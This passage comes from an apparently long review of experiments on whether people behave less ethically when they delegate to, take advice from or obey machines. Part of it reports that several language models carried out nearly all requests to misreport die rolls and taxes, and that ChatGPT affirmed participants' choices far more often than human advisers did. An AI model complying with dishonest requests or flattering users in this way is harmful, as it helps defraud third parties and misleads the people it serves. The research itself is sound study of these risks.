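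This evidence supports the claim that the machine does not matter more strongly than the claim that delegation does. Delegating a decision can make people behave better or worse. When researchers had people do the same task with and without a machine, the machine often made little difference.

### How other people respond to the machine

The person on the other side of a decision may care a great deal whether a machine made it. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, ran an online experiment with 3,552 people. Most of them played five two-person games for money, and ChatGPT could decide for one of the players. In some versions it took over at random, and in others the player chose whether to delegate. Partners who knew ChatGPT might be deciding made one decision in case they faced a human and another in case they faced ChatGPT.

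| What the partner did | Facing a human | Facing ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the other player with money | 73% | 62% |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt, a game of joint effort | 77% | 70% |
| Picked the most popular option in a matching game | 69% | 60% |

These choices reduced expected earnings by about 6 per cent on average. Petrova (2026) explains in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* that although ChatGPT usually made generous and cooperative choices, partners held back because they expected it to be less fair than a person.

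Partners behaved much the same whether the other player had chosen to delegate or ChatGPT had taken over by chance, so, contrary to the view, they seem to have reacted to the machine and not to the delegation. But the experiment had no human delegates, and some of the distrust might also have appeared if a stranger had made the decision. The people who became less cooperative were also the partners, not those acting through the machine.

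Dvorak and colleagues tell us less about the people who delegated. Players delegated 38 per cent of their decisions to ChatGPT when their partner would know and 42 per cent when the partner would not. They could not tell ChatGPT to be selfish in a particular game, but some could personalise it beforehand by answering seven either-or questions, one of which was "selfishness or altruism". This option did not make delegation more popular, as it might have if people had mainly wanted a machine to be greedy for them. The preference for hidden delegation more likely reflects a wish to avoid the partner's distrust.

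*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025) bears more directly on the principal's motives. Participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient, and could involve ChatGPT in making the transfer, though this took longer. About 35 per cent did so, and they gave the recipient significantly less. They may have differed from the others to begin with, but they were probably not greedier, since participants with a more generous disposition were more likely to involve ChatGPT. People who assigned more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to use it.

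Tontrup and Sprigman included a control condition that replaced ChatGPT with an ordinary program and kept the procedure the same, to isolate the effect of a machine that seems capable of bearing responsibility. Kirchkamp and Strobel's computer only followed known odds, and the machines in Studies 1 and 2 were a few lines of code. If people can shift responsibility only to something that seems to make decisions, results from such simple programs may understate the effect of delegating to a chatbot. But the principals in Study 3 were writing to a chatbot, and they asked it for about as much cheating as they asked of people.

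### Vaguer instructions and more delegation

Köbis and colleagues accept much of this. They write that their results do not necessarily mean people ask machines for more unethical behaviour than they ask of other people. In the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, Zoe Rahwan says with similar care that AI can lead people to request things they would not do themselves, "nor *potentially* request from other humans" (emphasis added). Köbis and colleagues argue that machines can still increase dishonesty, even if the instructions people give them are no more dishonest than those they give other people.

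One reason is that people can instruct machines in ways they rarely instruct each other, such as with a dial marked "maximize profit". Participants requested cheating far more often through training data and the dial than through plain language or explicit rules.

A defender of the view can answer that managers do something similar when they set an ambitious sales target and don't ask how their staff will meet it. An experiment could settle the matter by giving principals the same dial and telling half of them that a person will carry out the setting. Köbis and colleagues did not include this condition in Studies 1 and 2. If principals turned the dial just as far for a person, its vagueness would explain their dishonesty, and the machine would matter only because machines so often come with vague controls. That would be reason enough for designers of tax software to worry, but it would not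 show that people feel freer to be dishonest because their delegate is a machine.

The other reason is that machines make delegation cheap. Suppose a hundred people report their own die rolls. At the rates in these experiments, about five will cheat. If all hundred delegate in plain language instead, about 25 will ask for cheating, whether their delegates are people or machines. Few people would pay someone to report die rolls for them, but a chatbot costs almost nothing, so many more could delegate. These figures come from different samples and are only illustrative. The argument also applies only to people who would otherwise have done the task themselves. If the hundred already had human assistants, replacing them with chatbots would leave the number of dishonest requests about the same, although machines comply more often. Köbis and colleagues add that machines may leave more evidence,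 which could discourage some people.

It is unclear whether people will delegate more moral decisions to machines. In an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl, which Kirchkamp and Strobel describe, people had to hand a decision affecting a third party to either a human or an algorithm that reproduced earlier human behaviour. Only 27 per cent chose the algorithm. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) found the opposite preference in two experiments with 5,639 participants. Participants could choose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children, or delegate the choice. Those who could delegate to an AI did so significantly more often than those who could delegate to another participant.

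The results may conflict because Gogoll and Uhl's participants had to choose between a human and a machine, whereas Hüholt and Szech offered each person only one of them, with the option of deciding for themselves. A person who would rather not decide may welcome an AI, even if they would choose a human when offered both. Hüholt and Szech also found that people rated AI's moral abilities more highly when they could delegate to it, especially if real donations depended on the choice, which suggests that they were persuading themselves to delegate. Nobody in these experiments could profit from the decision, so the results concern the wish to avoid a hard choice more than the wish to cheat. They support the prediction that machines will make delegation more frequent, and they are evidence against the idea that people regard a machine as just another intermediary.

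## The view that people follow a machine's request as they would a person's

A machine can also make the request. It may advise a person to lie or order them to hurt someone, and the person then carries out the act. The excuse left to them is that it was the machine's idea. Experiments on people who instruct machines cannot test how well that excuse works.

One view is that people respond to a machine's request much as they would to a person's. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons to doubt this. People tend to distrust algorithms on moral questions, and another person's advice is better evidence of what people generally accept. But a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so its advice might seem a better guide to common opinion than one stranger's. The case for no difference is that someone tempted to cheat mainly wants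 a justification, and advice from either source provides one. Researchers who study robots often make the same prediction based on the "media equation", the theory that people treat computers as if they were people.

On this view, people follow requests from machines, and do so about as readily as they follow requests from people. The second claim is harder to establish, because a finding of no difference supports it only if the request changed what people did and the experiment had enough participants to detect a difference between human and machine requests.

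### Advice to lie about a die roll

Leib and colleagues first asked 367 people to write at least 50 words of advice to someone who was about to report a die roll for money. Some writers could win a £3 bonus if a reader then reported the true roll, and the others could win it if a reader reported a six. The researchers then trained GPT-J, an open-source language model, on the honest and the dishonest texts separately and had it generate new advice of each kind. Two coders checked samples of the human and AI texts for coherence and clarity, and the researchers randomly picked 20 of each kind from those that passed.

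Another 1,817 people each rolled a die once in private and reported the result. One in ten of them received 50 pence per dot. One group read no advice. The rest each read one piece of advice, either honest or dishonest, written by a person or the model. Half of these readers knew the source, and the others knew only that the two sources were equally likely.

| Advice | Average report, source not disclosed | Average report, source disclosed |
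|---|---|---|
| Honest, from the AI | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Honest, from a person | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Dishonest, from the AI | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Dishonest, from a person | 4.6 | 4.6 |

People who read no advice reported 3.98 on average, so the AI's dishonest advice raised reports by about 15 per cent. That percentage understates the effect, because even completely honest people would average 3.5. People took about 19 per cent of the extra money that lying could earn them when they had no advice, and about 44 per cent after reading the AI's dishonest advice.

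Honest advice made no detectable difference, whoever wrote it. People seem to have followed advice only when it recommended what they were already tempted to do. The participants who lied kept the money, but if an AI system initiated wrongdoing by asking someone to falsify a record for another party's benefit, that person would not have the same temptation.

Among people who did not know the source, average reports after dishonest advice from the AI and from a person differed by less than 0.01, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.29 either way. That rules out a difference larger than about half the effect of the advice, but not a smaller one. Sixes made up 39 per cent of reports after a person's dishonest advice and 32 per cent after the AI's, though a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. In an appendix, Leib and colleagues compare statistical models of the whole dataset. The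 data were at least ten times more likely under a model in which only the kind of advice mattered than under any model that included the source or its disclosure.

Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, reran the main analyses on the original data and got the same results. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but they did not repeat the experiment with new participants.

Leib and colleagues also asked people who knew the source of their advice to divide responsibility for their report between themselves and the adviser. On a scale from 0 (all mine) to 100 (all the adviser's), the average was 28 for the AI and 27 for a person. On average, then, people kept most of the responsibility and assigned about the same share to an AI as to a person.

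The guilt ratings give less support to the idea that advice serves as an excuse. People rated their guilt at 11 out of 100 after dishonest advice, 8 after no advice and 4 after honest advice. If dishonest advice had relieved people of guilt, one might expect the group that read it to report the least, but that group also lied more and so had more to feel guilty about. People who had read dishonest advice did rate lying as more justifiable (41 out of 100) than those who had read honest advice (28). The researchers asked only after people had reported their rolls, so some may have adjusted their opinion to fit what they had just done.

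### Telling people that an AI wrote the advice

Many governments and researchers want AI systems to identify themselves, and the EU's AI Act requires this of chatbots. In this experiment, disclosure did not make people more honest. After dishonest advice from the AI, people reported 4.59 on average if they did not know the advice came from an AI and 4.61 if they did.

Participants who were not told whether a text came from a person or an AI could not tell. Leib and colleagues offered them a chance to win £1 by guessing the source, and they guessed "AI" for about 57 per cent of both the AI's texts and the human ones. Disclosure therefore told the other participants something they would not have worked out themselves, but it did not change how they behaved.

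The content of the disclosure may be part of the explanation. It told readers that the algorithm had learned from other participants' advice, so they could reasonably have taken its output as a summary of what people like themselves thought, and therefore as almost human advice. The experiment cannot show how people would react to an AI system that came up with a dishonest plan without such human backing. Readers also did not know that the original writers could earn money by persuading them. A warning that an adviser stands to gain might have more effect than a label saying "AI".

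### A current model in live conversation

GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, and participants read one short text from it and could not reply. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used a much newer model, ChatGPT-5.5, and let people talk to it. Participants decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided without advice.

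People rated ChatGPT as more rational and more trustworthy than the human advisers, and its advice as more convincing, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. But the amounts they donated did not differ significantly. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice.

This result is compatible with the view but adds little support, because neither adviser detectably changed what people did. The chat logs contain a possible explanation. ChatGPT affirmed what the participant was doing in 87 per cent of conversations, against 47 per cent for human advisers, and almost never challenged it. When advisers suggested a donation, the average was about £37 from ChatGPT and £36 from people. ChatGPT's suggestions were close to what participants were inclined to give, although when Maier and colleagues asked the model directly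 how it would divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts.

Neither adviser had instructions to argue for a particular choice, so the experiment doesn't show how far a current model could push someone who resisted. Another problem, which will probably become more common, is that only 64 per cent of the people who talked to a human adviser believed the adviser was human, even though the researchers had promised no deception. The donation results were the same when Maier and colleagues looked only at those who believed it.

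Other recent evidence goes against this view. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment by Babin and Chauhan (2026) in which human advice made people more generous in economic games than AI advice did. If that result holds up, the source of the advice may matter more when the advice is to give money away than when it is to take it.

### Moral judgements and the use of reasons

People may also adopt a machine's moral opinion, which could matter before anyone asks them to act. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this with the "bridge" dilemma, which asks whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway tram from killing five people. Before answering, each participant read advice that ChatGPT had generated in December 2022. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT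 and others that it came from a "moral advisor". They also removed the supporting argument from half of the texts. The analysis covers 1,269 people who could later identify both the adviser and the advice.

| Adviser | Said pushing was right when advised to push | Said pushing was right when advised not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |
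| "Moral advisor", with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor", without reasons | 78% | 19% |

The advice had a large effect on opinion, and adding reasons did not increase it. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find dilemmas so uncomfortable that they welcome any way out. The study found no significant difference among the four versions in either column, but the gap between the columns was smaller for ChatGPT than for the moral adviser, with or without reasons. With reasons, ChatGPT's advice moved opinion by 43 percentage points and the moral adviser's by 57. The source may have mattered a little, because testing each column separately can miss a difference spread across both.

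Reasons did matter in an experiment with 165 people, reported in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026). It follows Solomon Asch's classic studies, in which people heard a whole group give the same wrong answer before giving their own. Participants considered 18 moral dilemmas, and in 12 of them they first heard an answer that most people in their culture would reject. One group heard it from a majority of other people on a video call, all working for the researchers. A second group heard it from what they believed was an AI system, and a third heard the same system add a sentence or two of philosophical justification. The "AI" was a set of prerecorded messages in a robotic voice. A control group answered without outside influence.

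The researchers measured conformity by how far each person's answers were from a set of reference answers, so a lower score means more conformity. The average was 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave only answers. Venerina and colleagues conclude that an AI that gives reasons has about as much influence as a group of people. The evidence for this is imprecise, because the margin of error on the comparison is about 0.3 either way, while the gap between the human majority and the AI without reasons is only about 0.4. The paper's description of the scoring is also hard to follow, since it derives the reference answers from the control group, whose views the scripted answers contradicted.

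The two experiments may have found different effects of giving reasons because they used different kinds of advice. In the bridge dilemma, many people are torn and can accept either answer. Venerina and colleagues deliberately chose answers that their participants would find wrong, and in interviews some people who heard these answers from the AI without reasons assumed that it was not yet fully trained. A request to do something plainly wrong is more like the advice in Venerina and colleagues' experiment. If that explanation is right, people may be much more likely to follow an AI system's request when it gives a reason, even one that is only a sentence long.

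Participants also wrote down their answers privately after saying them aloud. Among those who faced a human majority, 56 per cent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 per cent among those whose AI gave reasons. People often went along with the majority without believing it, whereas those who agreed with the AI seem to have believed their answers. One participant who heard the AI without reasons explained the difference: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

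Similar conformity scores can therefore have different causes. Fear of disapproval can lead someone to take part in a wrong they privately reject, but this experiment provides little evidence that an AI causes this fear. The effect of persuasion may last longer, because someone who has accepted a reason can act on it without being watched.

### Orders from a robot

An order puts people under more pressure to comply than advice does. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) gave a humanoid robot the role of Milgram's experimenter. As in Milgram's studies, the shocks were fake and the "learner" in the next room was an actor. Milgram's scale went up to 450 volts, but ethical limits now restrict such studies to the first ten buttons, or 150 volts. Twenty people took orders from the robot and 20 from a professor.

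In each group, 18 of the 20 people pressed all ten buttons. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that both people who defied the robot stopped at the eighth button, while one of those who defied the professor stopped at the seventh and the other at the ninth. Konrad Maj, who supervised the experiment, said that to the team's knowledge it was the first to show that people will harm another person when a robot tells them to.

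The robot's result, 18 out of 20, is good evidence that most people in this situation will obey a robot. The true rate could be anywhere from roughly 70 to 97 per cent, and even 70 per cent is alarming. But the result is poor evidence that people obey a robot *as readily* as a person. The professor's result has the same range, so the two true rates could differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction.

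The experiment could have detected only a large difference. With 18 people obeying the professor, the usual exact test would have called the result significant only if 11 or fewer had obeyed the robot. If 12 had obeyed it, a gap of 30 percentage points, the difference would still not have been significant.

The short scale makes differences even harder to detect. In an earlier Polish study with a human experimenter, Doliński and colleagues also found that 90 per cent of people continued to the end of the scale, as The Psychologist reported. If nearly everyone obeys up to 150 volts, whoever gives the orders, the procedure cannot show whether people would stop obeying a robot sooner than a person at the higher voltages, where Milgram's participants heard the learner scream and then fall silent. The robot study was also run by a university, so some participants may have continued because they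 trusted the scientists who had set up the robot not to let it hurt anyone, rather than because the robot told them to.

Researchers have found similar obedience with milder tasks. *Would you Follow my Instructions if I was not Human?* (Schneeberger, Ehrhardt and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which 60 women received up to 18 increasingly uncomfortable instructions over video from either a woman or an animated character. The tasks included singing a song, imitating a monkey and throwing a coffee cup on the floor. Participants obeyed the animated character about as much as the woman and reported similar stress and shame. The paper also describes an experiment by Isabelle Menne in which 77 per cent of people carried out every embarrassing task for a human instructor and 76 per cent did so for a robot.

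Most of these tasks embarrass only the person who does them, but the last of Schneeberger's 18 was to pocket a pen discreetly on the way out. Other women who rated the tasks beforehand expected the theft to be slightly less uncomfortable than galloping across the room like a horse. Obedience to instructions like these may reflect people's willingness to look silly for a study more than their willingness to do wrong. Schneeberger and colleagues also cite two experiments with long, tedious work in which people did less for a robot than for a human.

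### A costly rule with no purpose

*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) makes the most precise comparison between a machine and a human authority. It uses the coins task, which measures whether people will follow a rule that costs them money. A participant sees 20 coins on a screen, each worth ten cents, and one disappears every second. The participant can press a stop button at any time to save the coins that remain. A sign on the screen changes from a minus to a plus after a while, and the rule is to press the button only after the change.

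The sign changes after 12 seconds, but participants do not know this in advance. Someone who follows the rule can keep at most 80 cents, while someone who ignores it and presses at once keeps $2. Nobody enforces the rule, and the instructions say that participants may stop whenever they like. The researchers check that everyone understands how the payment works.

Suri and colleagues told 487 Americans that ChatGPT had chosen the rule and 490 others that another user of the same survey website had chosen it. Both statements had some basis. The researchers had asked users of the site and ChatGPT whether they would impose the rule, and got a yes from 28 per cent of 291 users and in 45 of 100 separate chats with ChatGPT.

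The rule-following rate was 64.3 per cent when the rule came from ChatGPT and 63.9 per cent when it came from a person. Suri and colleagues had predicted that more people would follow the human's rule. To test whether the two rates were close enough to count as equal, they treated differences of up to 6.7 percentage points as negligible. They based this limit on their earlier estimate of how far people comply simply because they think the experimenter wants them to. The plausible range for the difference fell entirely within the limit, whereas the robot experiment could not rule out a difference of 20 points.

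People felt less close to ChatGPT than to a fellow user, with average ratings of 3.9 and 5.7 on an 11-point scale. Yet they expected about the same share of other people to follow the rule whether ChatGPT or a user had set it, and they disapproved of breaking it about as much in both cases.

Suri and colleagues divide the possible reasons for following such a rule into four: respect for rules as such, personal incentives, other people's expectations and concern for others' welfare. The coins task is designed so that incentives favour breaking the rule and nobody else's welfare is at stake, which leaves respect for rules and the wish to do what others do or approve of. The result shows that people extend these motives to a rule from ChatGPT.

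The same design makes the task weak evidence about wrongdoing. Someone who follows the coin rule loses $1.20 and harms nobody, so they have no moral reason to refuse. An accountant who falsifies an invoice at an AI system's request breaks a rule against fraud and makes somebody else pay. Respect for rules and the wish for approval are both reasons to do what the AI says in the coins task, but they would probably be reasons to refuse the invoice request. A person who waits for the sign to change might therefore be less likely than others to help with the fraud.

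The researchers' authority may also explain part of the result. Whatever the label said, the rule appeared in the instructions of a university study, so participants could have assumed that the researchers wanted them to follow it. In related work, Suri and colleagues found that compliance hardly changed whether they attributed the rule to the experimenter, a political ally, a political opponent or a stranger. People who follow a rule from almost anyone may not be paying much attention to who set it. They might pay more attention if the request were repeated, harmed someone or came from their supervisor. Some experiments do find less compliance with AI supervisors than with human ones.

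## The view that people refuse dishonest requests, and refuse machines more often

The experiments on advice, robots and rules mostly found that people followed machines about as readily as other people. Other experiments support a more hopeful view, that people limit wrongdoing by refusing to take part. Many refuse a dishonest request even when refusing costs them money, according to this view, and they refuse a machine more often than they refuse a person. The best evidence that people refuse comes from experiments in which a person made the request. The evidence that they refuse machines more often comes from research on AI supervisors.

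### Delegates with a reason to obey

In Study 3, principals wrote instructions telling someone else how to report their die rolls. Köbis and colleagues then recruited 975 people to act as delegates. Each delegate read four instructions, saw ten die rolls with each and reported them on the principal's behalf. The researchers picked one of the four instructions at random and paid the delegate five cents for every report that matched what the principal wanted. Two of the ten rolls were sixes, so a delegate who reported honestly when asked for ten sixes would earn ten cents instead of 50.

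Even so, the human delegates carried out only about 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, and in about half of cases they reported honestly instead. Among the language models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each carried out 98 per cent of such requests, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 per cent. Zoe Rahwan told Scientific American that "the machines were happy to comply, but humans were not". Human delegates overwhelmingly followed honest instructions, so carelessness cannot explain the difference.

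Köbis and colleagues tested whether machines complied more often because principals gave them blunter instructions than they gave people. They swapped the instructions, giving people the texts written for a machine and GPT-4 the texts written for people, and told neither which kind of delegate the principal had had in mind. GPT-4 still complied with requests for full cheating, and many people still refused. The gap also remained when outside raters, rather than the principals themselves, decided which instructions asked for cheating.

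Köbis and colleagues explain the gap by the moral cost of lying for a principal, which a person bears even when paid and a machine does not. The behaviour fits this explanation, but delegates' answers about how guilty and responsible they felt showed no clear pattern, and neither did the principals' answers in Studies 1 and 2.

### Refusing, or meeting halfway

The tax task in Study 4 gives a less flattering picture of the human delegates. Another 869 people declared income on behalf of principals, with up to a dollar at stake for matching what the principal wanted. Köbis and colleagues report what people and language models did with each kind of instruction:

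| The principal wanted | Delegate | Declared everything | Declared part | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Person | 90% | 10% | 1% |
| Honesty | Machine | 94% | 4% | 1% |
| Partial cheating | Person | 57% | 41% | 2% |
| Partial cheating | Machine | 61% | 30% | 8% |
| Full cheating | Person | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Full cheating | Machine | 35% | 4% | 61% |

When principals wanted to declare nothing, people declared nothing 26 per cent of the time and machines 61 per cent. But people and machines were equally likely to declare everything. People differed from machines mainly in cheating less than the principal wanted, not in refusing to cheat. When principals asked for partial cheating, people complied somewhat more often than machines did.

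Some of these compromises may have been closer to obedience than they look. The researchers paid delegates a bonus for declaring an income in the bracket the principal intended, so a delegate who declared a few cents might have earned the bonus and still counted as a partial cheater. Others may have wanted to help the principal without taking everything from the Red Cross. In the tax experiment, delegates reduced the wrong more often than they prevented it, while in the die-roll experiment about half prevented it.

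Employees describe something similar. *Supervisor Requests for Unethical Actions*, an article by the organisational psychologist Paul Spector, describes research on workers whose human supervisors had asked them to do things such as forge patient records or charge customers for goods they never received. Roughly a third said they had complied, a third said they had refused, and a third said they had complied in part, sometimes after negotiating. These are self-reports, and it is easier to admit to refusing than to forging a record. But the requests were serious and the supervisors had real power, so the research has some of the realism that die-roll tasks lack.

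### How much a refusal is worth

How well a 40 per cent compliance rate prevents wrongdoing depends on how many helpers a plan needs and how many people the instigator can ask. If three people must all agree, and each independently has a 0.4 probability of agreeing, the plan goes ahead about 6 per cent of the time. If one helper is enough and the instigator can ask three people in turn, it goes ahead about 78 per cent of the time. The principals could not ask again after a refusal, and the delegates could not warn anyone, so the experiments did not test whether principals would persist or delegates would report them.

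Refusing was also easy. The request came in writing from an absent stranger who could not argue or retaliate. In the die-roll task, refusing cost at most 40 cents, and there was a one-in-four chance that it cost anything. That may be why these delegates resisted much more than the volunteers in the Polish robot experiment. Nine in ten of those volunteers pressed every shock button, with a robot or a professor there to urge them on.

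In Studies 3 and 4, the requests always came from people. The delegates knew that people in an earlier experiment had written the instructions, and the machines only received requests. The results are therefore good evidence that people often balk at another person's dishonest request, but they don't directly show what the same people would have done if an AI system had made the request.

How often machines comply can also change. Köbis and colleagues tried adding warnings to the prompts, either in the background instructions that a company gives a model or at the end of the principal's text. A general reminder about fairness and integrity made GPT-4 mostly honest about the die rolls. The three newer models mostly kept cheating until a sentence at the end of the principal's text told them that they were not permitted to misreport under any circumstances. All four models date from 2023 and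 2024, so their compliance rates are no guide to those of current models. However, Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes research from July 2026 that still found deference. Language models played bosses and subordinates, and the subordinates were more likely to follow unsafe requests from those above them. A person in the chain may still add resistance that a machine would not.

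### When the supervisor is an AI

In *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2024) compared how employees respond to unethical instructions from human and AI supervisors. Across four experiments with 1,701 participants in total, employees were consistently less willing to follow such instructions from an AI supervisor.

Lanz and colleagues preregistered their fourth experiment, in which participants had money at stake, and found the same result as in their earlier experiments. This answers the objection that people may say they would defy an AI but then do as it tells them. The experiment is the most direct evidence for the view, because a machine made an unethical request and the participants' choice had consequences.

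Their explanation is perceived mind, meaning how far people see the supervisor as able to think and feel. In the first experiment, perceived mind helped explain the difference between the human and AI supervisors. The second and third experiments varied it directly, first by comparing two AI supervisors that differed in apparent mind, then by comparing two human supervisors who did. This is a better test than comparing a human with an AI, because they differ in many other ways too. One plausible reason mind would matter is that people obey a supervisor partly because they assume the supervisor has understood the situation and will care if they refuse.

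Lanz and colleagues used a causal forest, an algorithm that searches for the kinds of people in whom an effect is larger or smaller, and found that the gap between adherence to human and AI supervisors depended on employees' age and on their tendency to comply without dissent. The average gap can therefore mislead, because someone looking for an accomplice would do better to approach the most compliant employee than a typical one. People could also follow an AI supervisor less often than a human one and still follow it far too often.

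### When the AI asks for something good

If people resist AI supervisors because they object to wrongdoing, they should have no such trouble with an AI that asks them to do good. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2025), in *Employees adhere less to advice on moral behavior from artificial intelligence supervisors*, tested this in six experiments with 1,642 participants, counting those in pilot studies. A 2024 preprint of the paper describes them in detail. Participants imagined working for a company and said how much time, money or effort they would give to a good cause. They then read a recommendation from a supervisor, either a human or an algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers scored how far they moved:

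compliance = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (recommendation − first answer)

A score of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it in full. Someone who plans to volunteer 100 hours a year, reads a recommendation of 416 and settles on 258 scores 0.5.

| What the supervisor recommended | Human supervisor | AI supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 416 hours a year of environmental volunteering | 0.67 | 0.34 |
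| 98,000 steps in a week for a disability charity | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 5,600 yuan for a team member in hardship | 1.02 | 0.67 |
| 5,600 yuan for earthquake relief, if the supervisor would assess the donation | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 5,600 yuan for a colleague's sick child | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| 416 hours a year at a children's home | 0.72 | 0.42 |

The AI had less influence every time. Each gap is modest compared with the variation between people, and the one in the first row falls just short of statistical significance after adjusting for age, gender and familiarity with AI. Six results in the same direction are more convincing than any one of them. But no participant actually gave up a weekend or any money, and as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, people don't always do what they say they would.

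Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to "evaluation apprehension", or worry about being judged, which was weaker with an algorithm than with a human. The earthquake experiment is the best evidence for this because it varied the worry directly. Half of the participants read that the supervisor would assess everything they did, including the donation, and the other half read that it would assess only their work. The human supervisor had more influence than the AI in the first group, but there was no significant difference in the second.

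Worry about being judged probably explains only part of the gap between the human and the AI. It accounted for roughly a ninth of the gap in the experiment about the team member in hardship, and about two-fifths in the one about the sick child. Xu and colleagues also tested whether perceived mind explained the gap, and overall they found no clear evidence that it did. The estimate was so imprecise that mind could have explained most of the gap or none of it, so the result does not clearly contradict Lanz and colleagues. One component of perceived mind, the supervisor's perceived ability to communicate, did help to explain the gap. The two explanations also overlap, because people have little reason to fear being judged by something that cannot form an opinion of them.

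If that is right, an AI that seems more human should have more influence. In the last experiment, some participants had a supervisor called Archie, which introduced itself in the first person ("Hi! I'm Archie"), while others read a third-person description of an algorithm called CyBer. Compliance was 0.62 with Archie, 0.42 with CyBer and 0.72 with the human supervisor. An instigator could easily make an AI seem more human in this way, but that may not always increase compliance. Georgia Tech describes experiments by Scott-Sharoni, including a cooperation game and a driving simulation, in which humanlike AI influenced behaviour less. She attributes this to people's tendency to see machines as more objective than humans. Seeming human may therefore increase an AI's influence when people comply for fear of being judged, but reduce it when they comply because they trust the AI's accuracy.

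### Moral resistance or plain disregard

Lanz and colleagues found that people follow an AI supervisor less than a human one when it asks for something unethical, and Xu and colleagues found the same for ethical requests. A general disregard for machines would explain both results, while moral resistance would explain only the first, so disregard is the better explanation until someone shows that the gap between human and AI supervisors is larger for unethical requests. A single experiment could test this by having both kinds of supervisor make both kinds of request. Comparing the gaps across the two papers would not, because the tasks were too different.

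Research on how people judge an AI's own misdeeds also suggests that they refuse AI supervisors out of disregard rather than indignation. In *Moral deficiency in AI decision-making*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that people reacted less strongly to an immoral decision by an AI than to one by a human. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the same perception that AI has less of a mind. If indignation explained the refusals, people would probably find an AI's wrongdoing at least as offensive as a person's.

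Disregarding AI supervisors would protect people from a corrupt one, but it would also lead them to ignore a conscientious one that told them to correct the accounts. It could also make wrongdoing easier. *How AI Reshapes Human Morality*, a review of the psychological research, argues that people who deal with AI become less sensitive to social evaluation, and that this may make them behave less ethically. Someone who doesn't care about a machine's judgment has less reason to obey it, but also less reason to feel ashamed in front of it. If they are already tempted by what it proposes, the loss of shame could affect them more than the weaker pressure to obey.

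### Why some experiments find a gap and others do not

The experiments that compared a machine's request with a person's differ in at least four ways:

| Experiment | Request | Who made it | Stakes | Compliance with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanz and colleagues | Something unethical | A supervisor | Money, in the last of four experiments | Lower |
| Xu and colleagues | Something generous | A supervisor | Imagined | Lower |
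| Leib and colleagues | A lie for one's own gain | An adviser | Money | About the same |
| Suri and colleagues | A costly rule that protects nobody | A stranger | Money | The same |
| Grzyb and colleagues | Painful shocks to another person | An experimenter | Apparent harm | The same, among only 40 people |

The harmfulness of a request does not explain which of these results show a gap between how people respond to humans and to machines. The harmless rule in the coins task produced no gap, but dishonest advice produced no detectable gap either, whereas generous advice did produce one. How tempted people are to comply may matter more than the harm involved.

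The use of hypothetical choices explains more of the gaps. People asked to imagine an AI supervisor may be reporting what they think of AI, and paid choices don't always follow such opinions. In the coins task, people felt less close to ChatGPT but followed its rule just as often. This would probably be enough to explain the gaps if they all came from imagined choices, but Lanz and colleagues found one in a paid experiment, so there is reason to look further.

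The requester's position is the most promising explanation for why only some experiments found a gap. In those that did, the human was a supervisor, whose good opinion is worth having. In the coins task and the advice experiment, the human was an anonymous stranger with no power over anyone, and so had little authority that the machine lacked. Participants in the coins task reported almost identical trust in the two rule setters, 2.87 out of 5 for AI and 2.83 for other users. Xu and colleagues' earthquake experiment also fits this explanation, since the human supervisor's advantage disappeared when the supervisor would not be assessing the donation. The robot experiment appears to be an exception, because a professor has authority, but it was too small to rule out a gap like the one Xu and colleagues found.

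On this explanation, the gap exists because human supervisors have power that AI systems lack, and it could shrink if employers let AI systems decide who gets promoted or dismissed. An algorithm that assessed every donation still had less influence than a human who did so, but participants only had to imagine the assessment. Somebody whose pay really depended on the algorithm might worry much more about its judgement.

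The gap between how often people refuse machines and how often they refuse humans may also have narrowed as people grew used to machines telling them what to do. Lanz and colleagues published their results online in March 2023, only months after ChatGPT appeared, and Xu and colleagues submitted theirs in January 2024. Suri and colleagues ran the coins task in December 2025, and by then their participants had mildly favourable attitudes to AI on average. But Leib and colleagues found no gap in a paper also published in 2023, so the date cannot be the whole explanation. Repeating the paid experiment by Lanz and colleagues with a current chatbot as the supervisor would show how much of the gap is left.

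## Does acting with a machine weaken the feeling of control?

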